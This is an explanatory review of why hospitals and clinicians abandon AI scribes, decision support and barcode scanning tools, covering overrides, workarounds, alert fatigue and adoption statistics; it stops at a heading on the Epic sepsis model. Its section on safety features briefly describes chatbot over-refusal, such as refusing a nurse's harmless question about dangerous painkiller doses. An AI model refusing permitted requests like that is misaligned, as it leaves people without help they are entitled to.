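# Why clinical and enterprise AI tools get abandoned, and what that means for safe design

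## What counts as abandonment, a workaround and safety friction

Many of the AI tools that hospitals and companies buy end up with few regular users. Some staff never open the tool, some drop it after a few months, and others keep using it but find ways around its warnings and checks. Medical informatics researchers have studied this behaviour since at least the early 2000s, mostly in older software, and researchers have recently begun studying it in chatbots and coding assistants. Once users abandon a tool, its warnings no longer protect anyone. It is harder to establish whether the warnings themselves cause people to leave, partly because studies use the same few terms to mean different things.

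Before giving a drug, a nurse with a barcode scanner scans the packet and then the patient's wristband, and an alarm goes off if the drug does not match the patient or the order. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) examines such scanners at five hospitals. Suppose the patient is asleep with the wristband under the blankets. The nurse can comply by waking the patient. The nurse can override the check by giving the drug, charting it without a confirming scan and entering a reason. The nurse can work around the check by scanning a spare copy of the patient's barcode. Koppel and colleagues found such copies stuck to desks, doorjambs and clipboards, and sometimes worn on the nurse's own sleeve. Or the nurse can abandon the scanner and go back to reading labels by eye.

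A doctor can stop using an optional AI note-taker at any time, but a nurse can hardly abandon scanning when the hospital requires it. Evidence from compulsory hospital software therefore applies only partly to tools that people are free to drop.

### Starting, stopping and cancelling

*Nonadoption* means never starting to use a tool one has been given, and *abandonment* means starting and then stopping. *Sociotechnical influences on the adoption and use of AI-enabled clinical decision support* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, and the reasons for each can be quite different. In January 2025 Vanderbilt University Medical Center gave over 2,400 clinicians access to an *ambient AI scribe*, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025)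 reports the reasons for limited use. Clinicians who never tried the scribe had an Android phone (the tool ran only on Apple devices), had no time to set it up, or did not know it existed. Those who tried it and cut back complained that the notes were too wordy, contained errors, or took longer to edit than the old way of working. Nonadoption is weak evidence about a tool's safety checks because people who never open the tool never encounter them, although its reputation may play some part.

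Both people and institutions can stop using a tool or never start. A doctor who no longer opens an AI scribe has abandoned it. So has a hospital that lets the contract lapse, even if its doctors liked the tool. An organisation can also stay signed up while hardly anyone uses the tool. *Beyond Adoption* (Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the NASSS framework for explaining why health technologies fail to last, cites an audit of remote consultations in Norway. Three quarters of hospitals had adopted them in principle, but in 2013 fewer than 1% of outpatient consultations in the participating specialties were remote.

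*Sustained use* is continued use in ordinary work after the launch period or trial has ended. During a trial, a participant may stop using the tool but stay in the study, or drop out of the study. Eysenbach's *The Law of Attrition* (2005) treats these as separate events. A trial's dropout rate is therefore a poor measure of abandonment.

The *fallback option* is how a user does the work after abandoning a tool: with another model, with an unapproved tool, or unaided. Schaffernak and colleagues write that some nurses in Thai clinics abandoned an AI eye-screening tool and returned to their old routine. That routine meant sending photographs to a specialist elsewhere and waiting up to ten weeks, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review.

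### Safety features and what they cost

*Clinical decision support* is software that gives clinicians patient-specific warnings, predictions or recommendations. Some of its warnings are *soft stops*, which the user can dismiss. A *hard stop* is a block that the user cannot override, or can override only with someone else's permission; *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* gives the example of a call to a pharmacist. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as editing files or running commands, have *approval steps*, where they wait for a person's approval before acting. A chatbot's *refusal* is its declining of a request, and an *over-refusal* is a refusal of a harmless request, such as when a nurse asks what dose of a painkiller is dangerous, in order to avoid it, and gets no answer.

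*Safety friction* is the extra time, extra effort or loss of function that a safety feature causes for the user. Ordinary annoyance with bad software does not count, though in practice the two are hard to tell apart. Vanderbilt's training materials for the scribe stressed that clinicians must read and edit each draft because the tool can make errors, and some clinicians found that editing took longer than writing the note themselves. Some of that time goes to checking for errors and some to trimming wordy text, and a record of total editing time would not separate the two.

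An *override* dismisses a warning in a way the system permits. A *workaround* completes the task while skipping a step the system was designed to require. For example, a nurse who charts a dose without scanning the patient's wristband and enters "wristband missing" has overridden the check, and a manager can see this in the record. If the nurse instead scans a copy of the patient's barcode on the doorjamb, that is a workaround, and the record shows a normal scan.

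The literature does not follow this distinction. Koppel and colleagues include some overrides among their 15 types of workaround. *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage* also counts it as a workaround when doctors override an alert to get urgent medicine to a patient. It mentions doctors who order the *wrong* drug on purpose because the alert will then suggest the right one, so a workaround need not be a sign of carelessness. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* excludes one-time errors and stopgaps during system downtime. Anyone comparing workaround rates between studies first has to check what each study counted.

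Some cases are hard to classify. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users of AI agents who turn on a "YOLO mode" that allows every action without asking. Because the system offers this mode, turning it on is best seen as a single override that covers all future requests. *Unapproved AI use*, often called shadow AI, means using AI tools at work that the employer has not authorised. It can be a workaround, as when an employee pastes a refused request into a personal chatbot account, but it can also have nothing to do with safety features if the employer offers no tool.

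*Alert fatigue* is falling attention to warnings because most of them have proved unimportant, and *approval fatigue* is the same decline in attention to approval requests. Both are awkward to measure because their definitions include a cause. A doctor who dismisses nine warnings in ten may have stopped reading them, or may have read all ten and judged nine irrelevant. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found a working definition of alert fatigue in only one of 22 systematic reviews, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. They suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. If people override every type at about the same rate, however relevant it is, fatigue is the likelier explanation; if the rates differ a lot, people are still choosing, perhaps badly. They propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in *appropriate*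 responses from an established baseline, but nobody has validated this measure yet.

### What each measure misses

Usage logs are the easiest data to collect. They record who opened a tool and how often, and researchers use them to compute retention, the share of starters still active after some period. That share depends on how "active" is defined. At Vanderbilt it meant at least one use in the past 30 days, so a doctor who tried the scribe once in that period counted the same as one who used it for every patient. Logs also don't show why people use a tool or stop using it. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of emergency departments, the clinicians classed as adopters used their scribe in a median of 16.2% of notes. Some of this selectivity may reflect good judgment rather than abandonment, because a scribe needs a conversation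 to record and a resuscitation doesn't provide one.

Override rates seem more closely related to safety, but they are easy to misread. Koppel and colleagues analysed a month of logs from four hospitals, covering 307,698 administrations of a drug, and found that nurses had overridden the medication check in 10.3% of them. In 24,620 of the 31,772 overrides with a usable reason, the nurse reported only that the barcode would not scan, so most of that 10.3% reflects failed scans rather than nurses rejecting warnings. Many systems do not keep the reason for an override. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* studied one Korean emergency department using a database that held neither reasons nor outcomes, so it could not distinguish sensible overrides from dangerous ones. Of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined, three reported whether overrides were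 appropriate.

High approval rates are also hard to interpret. A programmer who approves everything may trust the agent, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work.

Direct observation can reveal workarounds that logs cannot. Researchers found the spare barcodes on the doorjambs by shadowing nurses, interviewing them and sitting in on meetings. But observation covers few sites, and people who know they are being watched may behave better than usual. Koppel's team told the nurses that the study was about medication administration. For *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, researchers in four Dutch hospitals disguised the purpose of their observation, presumably to keep nurses from changing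 their behavior.

Surveys can reach people who never used the tool and ask them why, but the results depend on who answers. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 14% of 1,003 British general practitioners reported using an ambient scribe, but only 21% of those invited by email completed the survey, and the other 402 respondents came through a website advertisement with no known response rate. Vanderbilt surveyed only clinicians who had used its scribe at least once, and 22.1% replied. About nine in ten respondents said they would be disappointed to lose it, but they were quite possibly the keenest users.

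### One rollout, three headlines

Suppose a hospital gives a tool to 100 clinicians. Fifteen never start using it, and 10 of the other 85 have stopped by six months. Twenty-five use it in most of their visits.

- Nonadoption is 15 out of 100, or 15%.
- Abandonment is 10 out of the 85 who started, or about 12%.
- Heavy use is 25 out of 100, or 25%.

All three numbers are correct. The vendor can announce that 85% of clinicians adopted the tool, or that 88% of users stayed with it. A sceptic can reply that three quarters of the staff do not use it in most visits. The disagreement is about the 50 clinicians who have neither stopped using the tool nor come to rely on it, and none of the three numbers counts them separately.

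Real rollouts show the same pattern. At Vanderbilt, about half of the clinicians with access (1,223 people) had tried the scribe by the end of March 2025. Of those, 84% had used it in the past 30 days, and it contributed to 20.1% of visit notes in the final week. The choice of denominator can change the result even more than this. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026), a report on the Cleveland Clinic written jointly with the scribe's vendor, reports use in 70% of eligible visits after a year. That figure covers only "established users", meaning clinicians with at least 50 uses, so it leaves out anyone who tried the scribe ten times and gave up. Of all the clinicians who attended training, 84% had used the scribe at least once, which is a much weaker test.

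### Would they have stayed without the safety feature?

None of these figures explains a departure. For the design of safety features, the useful question is a counterfactual one: *would the same people have stayed if the same tool had lacked the safety feature?*

It is hard to tell from an ordinary case study whether safety friction causes abandonment, as the Thai eye-screening tool shows. To protect accuracy, its designers had it reject photographs below a set quality. In busy clinics with poor lighting, it rejected more than a fifth of them, and nurses lost time retaking or editing images that they believed showed no disease. This was a clear case of safety friction. But the internet connection was also slow in several clinics, and one nurse described screening only 10 patients in two hours. Some nurses went back to the old routine. They might have stayed with a more lenient tool, or the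 slow uploads alone might have been enough to make them stop. Observing the clinics cannot settle this, because there was no version of the tool without the quality check to compare.

Comparing tools that have a safety feature with tools that lack it also can't establish whether the feature drives users away, because designers put safeguards on the riskier tasks. Suppose 30 in 100 clinicians give up on any software for ordering dangerous drugs, because the work is difficult, and 10 in 100 give up on any software for routine orders. If a hospital puts hard stops only on the dangerous orders, the software with hard stops will lose three times as many users as the software without them, even though the hard stops drove nobody away. The riskiness of the task affects both whether there is a safeguard and whether users leave, which statisticians call confounding. The error can also run the other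 way. People with a risky task may put up with a burdensome safeguard because they have no good fallback, which would make the safeguard look harmless.

A finding counts as causal when it was random, or nearly random, which users encountered the safety feature, as in a trial that switches the feature on for a random half of users. If researchers observe only that people who saw more warnings stopped using the tool more often, the finding is correlational. Figures from a tool's seller are labeled separately as vendor-reported, because the seller has an interest in the result and often chooses the denominator.

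Few operators will switch off a safeguard at random, so it helps to find cases where its use already varies by chance. *RAW* (2026) proposes a way to do this for chatbot refusals. People who send alarming prompts presumably differ from people who ask for recipes, so a plain comparison of refused and answered users would confuse the effect of the refusal with the effect of the kind of request. But a language model's output is partly random, so the same model will sometimes refuse and sometimes answer nearly the same prompt. The method groups near-duplicate prompts from ordinary conversation logs, holds a risk score for their content roughly fixed, and compares how often users send another message after a refusal and after an answer. This works only if nothing else about the conversation affects both the refusal and the user's decision to continue. Not sending another message is also very different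 from abandoning the tool over six months, since a user who got a good answer may have no reason to write again.

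## How many clinicians keep using AI tools

Studies published so far, from only a few places, suggest that about half of clinicians try an AI scribe when their hospital offers one. Most of those who try it are still using it a year later, though often for a minority of their patients. Hardly any study follows the same clinicians for longer than a year, so nobody knows yet how long they keep using scribes in ordinary work.

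### Depth of use at five academic institutions

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) pooled records from five US academic institutions that introduced AI scribes between June 2023 and August 2025. Of 8,581 outpatient clinicians, 1,809 (21%) were "adopters", meaning they received access to a scribe, whether or not they ever opened it. Clinicians had to opt in at four of the five sites, and some sites limited who could do so. The other 79% therefore include both people who did not want a scribe and people who could not have one, and the study does not separate them. Mass General Brigham, which supplied 5,392 of the clinicians, lowered the overall rate because only 7% of its clinicians had access, compared with 45% at the other four sites combined.

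Of the 1,809 clinicians with access, 577 (32%) used the scribe in at least half of their visits. The 32% is a minimum because some vendors could not supply usage data for 452 adopters, and it counts all of them as falling below that threshold. Excluding them raises the share to 42.5%. If all of them had met the threshold, the share would be 57%.

To estimate time savings, the researchers compared the change in clinicians' working time after they got a scribe with the change over the same months for clinicians without one. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, adopters spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record and 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation. Heavy users spent 21.3 fewer minutes in the record and 27.3 fewer on documentation. Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly in either group.

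The correlation between use and savings doesn't show that lighter users would save 27 minutes too if they used the scribe more, though Rotenstein and colleagues do call for more training and support. Before they had a scribe, the later heavy users spent 7.9 hours in the record per eight scheduled hours, against 7.1 for the other adopters, so they had more time to save. A doctor whose visits suit a scribe will probably also both use it more and gain more from it.

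Mass General Brigham's press summary, *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, reports that heavy users had twice the reduction in record time and three times the reduction in documentation time. Those multiples hold only in comparison with lighter users, who saved 9.1 minutes of record time and 9.8 minutes of documentation time. Compared with the average adopter, heavy users saved about 1.6 times as much record time and 1.7 times as much documentation time.

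Rotenstein and colleagues give no count of people who stopped, and their firmest estimates cover only the first five months after access.

### An emergency network after a year

*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* counts clinicians who stopped using an AI scribe. Its 14 emergency departments rolled out the scribe in March 2025, and the researchers followed up in February and March 2026. Of 414 clinicians, 202 (48.8%) were active users and 20 (4.8%) had dropped out, though the main text defines neither term. The paper also reports a retention rate of about 91% among people who had ever used the scribe. That matches 202 of 222, so the other 192 clinicians had apparently never used it.

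The 4.8% dropout rate is easy to misread because it is a share of all clinicians, including those who never started. Among those who had started, 9% dropped out. Nonadoption was a much larger loss, since almost ten clinicians never started for each one who stopped.

The share of clinicians who had ever tried the scribe rose only slightly during that year, from 50.5% of 329 by June 2025 to about 54% of 414 by the following spring. But users were using it in more of their notes. The median user in the earlier period had used it in 16.2% of notes, whereas by 2026, 77.3% of active users were using it in more than 40%. Some of that rise may be an artefact, because the earlier figure seems to count each clinician's notes from all 14 months of the study, and most clinicians got the scribe only in the eleventh month. The article also gives the 77% in one place as a share of all the emergency clinicians,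 which would be a far stronger result, but the active users above the 40% mark were about 38% of all 414.

### Low dropout and light use

It can be true both that only a third of adopters use the scribe heavily and that hardly anyone stops using it. A doctor who turns it on for only a few patients a day counts as a lighter user in the study by Rotenstein and colleagues, and presumably as an active user in the emergency study.

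The two studies report similar usage when compared on a common base. At the academic institutions, between 32% and 57% of clinicians with access used the scribe in at least half of their visits. In the emergency departments, about 38% of clinicians used it in more than 40% of their notes. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because most of the academic adopters had asked for a scribe, while the emergency figure includes clinicians who never wanted one.

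### Growing totals

Clinicians in Spain used an ambient AI scribe in 2.7% of outpatient visits in September 2024 and 30.6% in December 2025, according to *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care*. Over the whole period, they used it in 2.3 million of 11.6 million visits (20.2%).

This is strong growth, but a total like this cannot show whether individuals stay, because new users make up for those who leave. In June 2025 alone, 758 clinicians started. Active users peaked at 4,633 in October and fell to 4,397 in December, so at least 236 of October's users were inactive in December, though some were no doubt on holiday. Measuring retention would require counting how many of the clinicians who started in a given month were still using the scribe six or twelve months later.

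*Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* reports a survey that included 240 general practitioners (GPs) who were using a scribe and 136 who had stopped. Past users made up 36% of respondents who had ever used one. This percentage is a dropout rate only if the survey was as likely to reach past users as current ones.

### Why pilots look better

Pilot studies report much heavier use than whole-hospital rollouts. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, describe a three-month pilot in a Hawaiian medical group. Of 80 clinicians, 79 finished the pilot, and 45 of those 79 used the scribe in at least 60% of their notes. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* reports that advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, used a scribe in 66.7% of 8,100 visits during an eleven-week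 pilot. Individual rates ranged from 30% to 89%, and nobody recorded why clinicians didn't use the scribe in the remaining visits.

Wright and colleagues report that clinicians at Vanderbilt used the scribe for 20.1% of visit notes, a much smaller share than in the pilots. This is partly because the figure includes the half of clinicians who never tried it. If those who had tried it saw about as many patients as their colleagues, they used it for perhaps 40% of their notes, which is still well below the share in the pilots.

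Pilot participants are volunteers, and pilots tend to screen them further. The Hawaiian group had agreed with the vendor to enroll at least 75 participants, and it replaced anyone who did not attend a training session and complete a survey before getting the scribe. At Vanderbilt, lack of time to set the tool up was one reason people did not adopt it. In Hawaii, people that busy would have left the sample before the counting began, so a completion rate of 79 out of 80 is less impressive than it sounds. The Hawaiian group also encouraged heavy use.

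Vendors also often help to run pilots. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* describes a three-month pilot at the University of Chicago in which volunteers had to take a live one-hour training session led by the vendor's technical support staff. Good training may help sustain use, so a hospital that buys the scribe for everyone and just sends a link to a video should expect lower figures.

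Researchers can also exclude people after collecting the data. Harvey and colleagues point out that an early Kaiser Permanente study of about 1,000 users analysed only those who had produced at least 100 notes with the scribe. The Cleveland Clinic's 70% figure from Merlino and colleagues has the same weakness because it covers "established users".

| Study | Denominator | Follow-up | What counts as use | Result |
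|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 1,809 clinicians with access, five US academic institutions | Firmest to 5 months | Scribe in at least 50% of visits | 32% (42.5% where use is known) |
| *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* | 414 clinicians, 14 US emergency departments | About a year | "Active", undefined | 48.8% active, 4.8% dropped out |
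| *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* | 11.6 million outpatient visits | 16 months | Visit completed with the scribe | 20.2% overall, 30.6% in the last month |
| Harvey and colleagues | 79 volunteers, one Hawaiian medical group | 3 months | Scribe in at least 60% of notes | 57% |
| *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* | 8,100 visits to pilot clinicians | 11 weeks | Visit with the scribe | 66.7% |

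### What randomised trials can add

Randomised trials of scribes use chance to decide which participants get a scribe, or when, which gives a fair estimate of how the scribe affects those participants' work. But they do not solve the volunteer problem, because the participants have usually agreed to take part.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. Rotenstein and colleagues describe a trial of this design in which one scribe cut documentation time by 9.5% and the other did not. Treating scribes as one category can mislead, because an average over several products can hide one that people have good reason to drop.

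The University of Wisconsin ran a trial without vendor funding, with the licences bought like any other software, according to Afshar and Baumann (2026) in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, which is mainly about well-being, reports that the researchers randomised 66 clinicians into three waves of 22.

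Neither trial varied a safety feature, and for use over time the evidence is still mostly observational.

### Older decision support

Clinical decision support has a much longer record than AI scribes. *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada et al., 2022) pooled 55 trials published between 2000 and 2020 in which clinicians could choose whether to use the software. Average uptake was 34.2% (95% confidence interval 23.2% to 47.1%).

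That average mixes three ways of counting. Uptake was 26.1% in trials that counted events, such as alerts that clinicians responded to, 32.9% in trials that counted patients or visits, and 65.6% in trials that counted clinicians who used the software at least once. The same behaviour can produce very different figures depending on the method. Suppose three clinicians each see ten eligible patients, and two of them use the software for five patients each. Uptake is 67% by clinician and 33% by patient.

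The 34.2% is hardly comparable with the Spanish scribe's 30.6%, because Kouri and colleagues counted only occasions on which the software could have been used, whereas the Spanish figure is a share of all outpatient visits, including any that did not suit a scribe. The trials also differed so much that the 34.2% average does not describe any particular tool. Still, if clinicians consult an optional safety tool on a third of the occasions it was built for, even good advice cannot protect patients on the other two thirds.

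True uptake may well be lower. Only 55 of the 443 otherwise eligible trials (12.4%) reported it, and Kouri and colleagues suspect that researchers are more likely to report uptake when it is high. In 48 of the 55, the software's developers were also the study's authors, a role similar to the vendor's in scribe pilots. A 2011 reporting guideline asks for uptake figures, but researchers omitted them about as often after its publication as before.

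Some of the systems added safety friction by requiring clinicians to give a reason when they overrode a recommendation. Uptake was, if anything, higher in the trials with this requirement. But only seven of the 58 trial arms in the analysis had it, and the confidence interval runs from roughly half the odds of use to more than ten times the odds, compared with arms without it. The result is also correlational, because the comparison is between different tools. Where uptake means responding to an alert, requiring a reason may raise the figure simply by forcing a response.

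### What changes over the years

These trials lasted ten months on average. *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) covers later years. It groups 67 papers on decision support in hospitals by how long after launch researchers collected their data. It describes what helped or hindered use but does not estimate how many people stopped.

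In the first six months after launch, clinicians complained that the tools interrupted their work and did not show their reasoning, and that they had received too little training. Between seven and twelve months, they began to doubt the data behind the recommendations, and studies reported delays in care and new kinds of error. Between two and five years, clinicians often weighed the advice against their own judgement and rejected it when the two conflicted. Workarounds were rare in the early studies and became a recurring theme only after more than five years.

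The review compares different systems at different ages and does not follow the same users over time, so it cannot show whether clinicians need years to learn a system well enough to work around it. Seven of the 11 studies in the oldest group concern alerts that interrupt the user, compared with 10 of the 28 in the first six months, so the workarounds may depend on the type of software rather than its age. Researchers may also be slower to look for workarounds while a system is new and people are still asking whether it works. Newton and colleagues excluded another 196 papers that did not state how long the system had been running.

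This evidence also omits hospitals that abandoned their software. A hospital that removed its software in the second year cannot supply a five-year study, so the oldest group contains only systems that lasted. Scribe research has the same gap. Rotenstein and colleagues chose institutions that had made scribes available and were willing and able to share data, and a hospital that had tried a scribe and cancelled the contract would have had little reason to join.

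The review also contains little long-term evidence on AI. Most of its systems follow fixed rules. Among the systems with data from more than two years after launch, it identifies only one as AI-based, a tool for blood transfusions.

### A patient app with usage logs

Patients gradually stop using tools too. Steele Gray, Chau and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Implementation and Effectiveness of the Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Tool*, tested an app in six primary care practices in Ontario. Older patients with complex needs used it to set health goals with a clinician and to record their progress. The study used a lenient measure of activity, counting patients as active in any month when the usage logs showed at least one log-in or entry.

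Of the 46 patients who consented, one withdrew before any data collection. Of the other 45, 17 never used the app after their training session, a nonadoption rate of 38%. Of the 28 who started, 21 used it as intended and seven stopped, an abandonment rate of 25%. The paper is inconsistent about whether those seven stopped before or after the three-month mark. Only three patients (7%) formally dropped out of the study. Safety friction can hardly explain the losses, since the app tracked goals and did not block unsafe actions. Even some committed patients stopped using the app once their clinicians became less involved.

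In this trial, patients who never used the app, or used it only briefly, returned fewer follow-up questionnaires than the rest. Judging the app by these questionnaires would therefore mean relying mainly on answers from patients who kept using it.

### A tool that GPs outgrew

A tool has not always failed when clinicians stop using it. The German program arriba-PPI helps GPs and patients decide whether the patient can stop taking proton pump inhibitors, which suppress stomach acid and which many people take for longer than they need. It shows a green, amber or red light for stopping. In a randomised trial, 49.2% of consultations with the program ended in a decision to reduce or stop the drug, and after six months the GPs who had it were prescribing 22.3% less than the control group.

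Most of the GPs interviewed about a computer program for deprescribing proton pump inhibitors (PPIs) stopped using it after the trial. *GP perspectives on a computer-assisted strategy to support PPI deprescribing* (Kornder, Bücker and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 26 of the 80 GPs in the program's arm of the trial, held on average almost five months after the six-month results. These were short telephone interviews, not usage logs, so they don't provide a dropout rate. Some GPs had used the program only because the study required it, but several said they had little more to learn from it once they had absorbed its main message. One had worked through the patients who might stop the drug and now kept the criteria in mind.

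A usage log would record that GP as having abandoned the tool. Whether patients lost anything depends on whether the GP keeps prescribing less, which the six-month result can't show because it predates the interviews. The explanation also fits some tools better than others. A GP can learn when a stomach drug is unnecessary, but can still mistype a dose they know, however often they have seen the warning that catches such slips.

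## Why clinicians and hospitals stop using AI tools

A GP who has learned what a program advises has a good reason to stop opening it. Clinicians and hospitals also drop tools because of price, missed diagnoses, extra log-ins or fear of being sued. They often have several reasons at once, so it is hard to say how often safety is the cause.

### The NASSS framework

Greenhalgh and colleagues built the NASSS framework by reviewing 28 earlier frameworks and following six technology programmes across more than 20 organisations for up to three years. Their fieldwork covered over 400 hours of observation, 165 interviews and 200 documents. The programmes included video consultations, pendant alarms and satellite trackers for people with cognitive impairment who wander from home.

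The framework asks how complex a project is in each of seven domains. Greenhalgh (2018), in *How to improve success of technology projects in health and social care*, compares a simple project to making a sandwich. A complicated project is like building a rocket, which has many parts but is still largely predictable, and a complex one is like raising a child. The domains are:

- The condition. A sprained ankle follows a predictable course, but psychosis in a patient who also has hepatitis and a drug dependency does not.
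- The technology. A telephone works on its own and is easy to replace. Software that must exchange data between several organisations is much harder to keep running.
- The value proposition, meaning what the supplier and the patients stand to gain. A tool may have a sound business case and proven benefits, or researchers may still be arguing about whether it works.
- The adopters. Some clinicians were reluctant to refer patients for remote heart monitoring because they feared for their jobs.
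- The organisation. Several organisations in the case studies had set aside no money beyond the price of the technology itself.
- The wider system. A government may tell hospitals to adopt a tool without funding it, or before regulators have taken a position.
- Adaptation over time. A small supplier may change its product whenever a hospital asks, until a large company buys it and sticks to the letter of the contract.

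Greenhalgh and colleagues concluded that complicated programmes were difficult but possible to implement, whereas programmes complex in several domains "rarely, if ever" became routine. Of the seven people who agreed to carry a tracker, three were still using it after 18 months. A prenatal diabetes clinic abandoned video consultations. Its patients usually saw several clinicians in one visit and kept their own paper notes, so the doctor on the video call did not have the notes. Two other services in the same hospital trust were doing about 20% of their follow-up consultations by video. Pendant alarms were the only patient-facing technology in wide use. Almost all the wearers had complex needs, so complexity in one domain evidently does not prevent wide use.

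### Has anyone tested the prediction?

The six programmes are not an independent test, because the researchers refined the framework while watching them. Greenhalgh and colleagues also wrote that they did not think anyone could firmly predict which elements would be critical in a given project. A proper test would have people score many tools before launch, then compare how many high-scoring and low-scoring tools were still in use years later. No published study seems to have done this for clinical AI.

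Most later studies have used the framework to explain known outcomes. Shin, Hamovitch and colleagues (2025), in *The NASSS (Non-Adoption, Abandonment, Scale-Up, Spread and Sustainability) framework use over time*, found 57 studies that had applied it by December 2022. Researchers applied it after implementation in 33 of them, before in 15 and during in eight. Almost all the studies reported barriers in more than one domain, so finding such barriers probably does little to distinguish projects that will fail from those that will last. The degree of complexity might still distinguish them, but researchers would need a consistent way to score it.

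The fullest use of NASSS on an AI tool from start to finish is *Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care* (Severinsen, Silsand and colleagues, 2026), which followed a Norwegian hospital trust as it bought and introduced software that looks for fractures in X-rays. The researchers held 65 interviews between 2021 and 2024 and reported problems to the project team as they found them. The trust had the tool running at all five of its sites by the end of 2023. This is a success for the evaluation, but it can't confirm the prediction, because the researchers were helping the team fix problems that might have made the project fail. They also found that the framework did not fully capture how work routines and users' opinions changed over time. A similar evaluation at a Brisbane hospital used NASSS to study how and why the integration of radiology AI succeeds or stalls.

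Schaffernak and colleagues interviewed 22 eye-care professionals and found influences on the use of AI in all seven NASSS domains. Only four knowingly used such tools in their clinical work, so most of the answers concern what people expected to matter. For now, a hospital can use NASSS to help decide what to ask before it buys a tool, but not to estimate how likely the tool is to last.

### Recurring causes

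*A comprehensive overview of barriers and strategies for AI implementation in healthcare* (Nair, Svedberg and colleagues, 2024) collects barriers from 38 published cases and 69 interviews and sorts them under 12 headings, including workflow, finance, training and maintenance. A list like this shows that a problem occurs, but not how often it leads anyone to stop using a tool.

The survey of British GPs in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* comes closer to a count of the reasons for stopping. The 136 past users could choose more than one reason.

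| Reason for stopping | GPs | Share of 136 |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of support from the practice | 44 | 32.4% |
| Medicolegal and liability issues | 38 | 27.9% |
| Scribe no longer available | 24 | 17.6% |
| Concerns about using AI scribes | 20 | 14.7% |
| High costs | 20 | 14.7% |
| Lack of perceived benefits | 13 | 9.6% |
| Official request to stop | 12 | 8.8% |
| Negative media reports | 5 | 3.7% |
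| Other | 17 | 12.5% |

Little added value ranks surprisingly low on this list. Of the 136 GPs, 88 intended to use a scribe again and only eight had ruled it out, so many had apparently stopped using a tool they still liked. Hospital executives complain of poor value more often. In Becker's Hospital Review's *AI regrets?*, the chief information officer of an Indiana health system says the organization took up interesting ideas before defining the problem they were meant to solve.

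Poor fit with workflow is a somewhat better supported explanation. In the GP survey, 55% of current users had a scribe built into their computer system, compared with 28% of past users. This is a correlation, and practices that pay for integration probably also give more help. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 review, points out that a model can be integrated into the patient record and still be useless if its output arrives too late or nobody is responsible for acting on it.

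Most of the evidence that checking an AI tool's output can take as long as doing the task comes from complaints, like those from Vanderbilt clinicians about editing an AI scribe's notes. *Understanding Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Electrophysiologist*, a narrative review for heart-rhythm specialists, lists tools that failed because doctors had to interpret the same data alongside the software. Neither source compares how long the work took with and without checking. Such a comparison would be valuable because checking protects patients from the tool's errors.

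Errors lead to abandonment partly by reducing clinicians' trust, which a hospital can build or lose before launch. The Norwegian hospital trust tested its fracture software on 1,600 images at the first hospital and about 300 at the others. Severinsen and colleagues found that clinicians' trust in the tool depended on this local testing. Even so, the tool was weaker on images of children and older adults, and at telling old fractures from new ones.

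Errors can build up unnoticed when AI tools aren't maintained. ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology policy office, reports that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Most of them did some evaluation or monitoring after launch, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, states that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated. These claims can both be true if hospitals monitor a few important models and neglect the rest. But neither source links poor monitoring to abandonment, and a hospital that never checks a model may well keep it for longer.

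Sometimes a hospital stops using an AI tool because the supplier no longer offers it, not because the hospital has judged its quality. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* compared the AI products on the European market in 2020 and 2023. Of the 100 products on the 2020 list, 13 had been discontinued or had disappeared from the register by 2023.

Whether a tool seems worth its cost often depends on whose budget pays for it. In Norway, patients waited less and made fewer emergency visits, but the radiologists saw little reduction in their workload at first. If the radiology department pays for software that mostly benefits patients and other departments, it may cancel a tool that is worth keeping for the hospital as a whole.

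The loss of a local champion, a colleague who promotes the tool and helps others use it, is a popular explanation for abandonment, but there is little direct evidence for it. Greenhalgh and colleagues describe champions as key to persuading their peers, and Nair and colleagues list appointing them as a strategy, but neither group measured what happens when a champion leaves. The most common answer in the GP survey, lack of practice support, might include the loss of a champion, but it might equally mean that the practice refused to pay.

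### The Epic sepsis model

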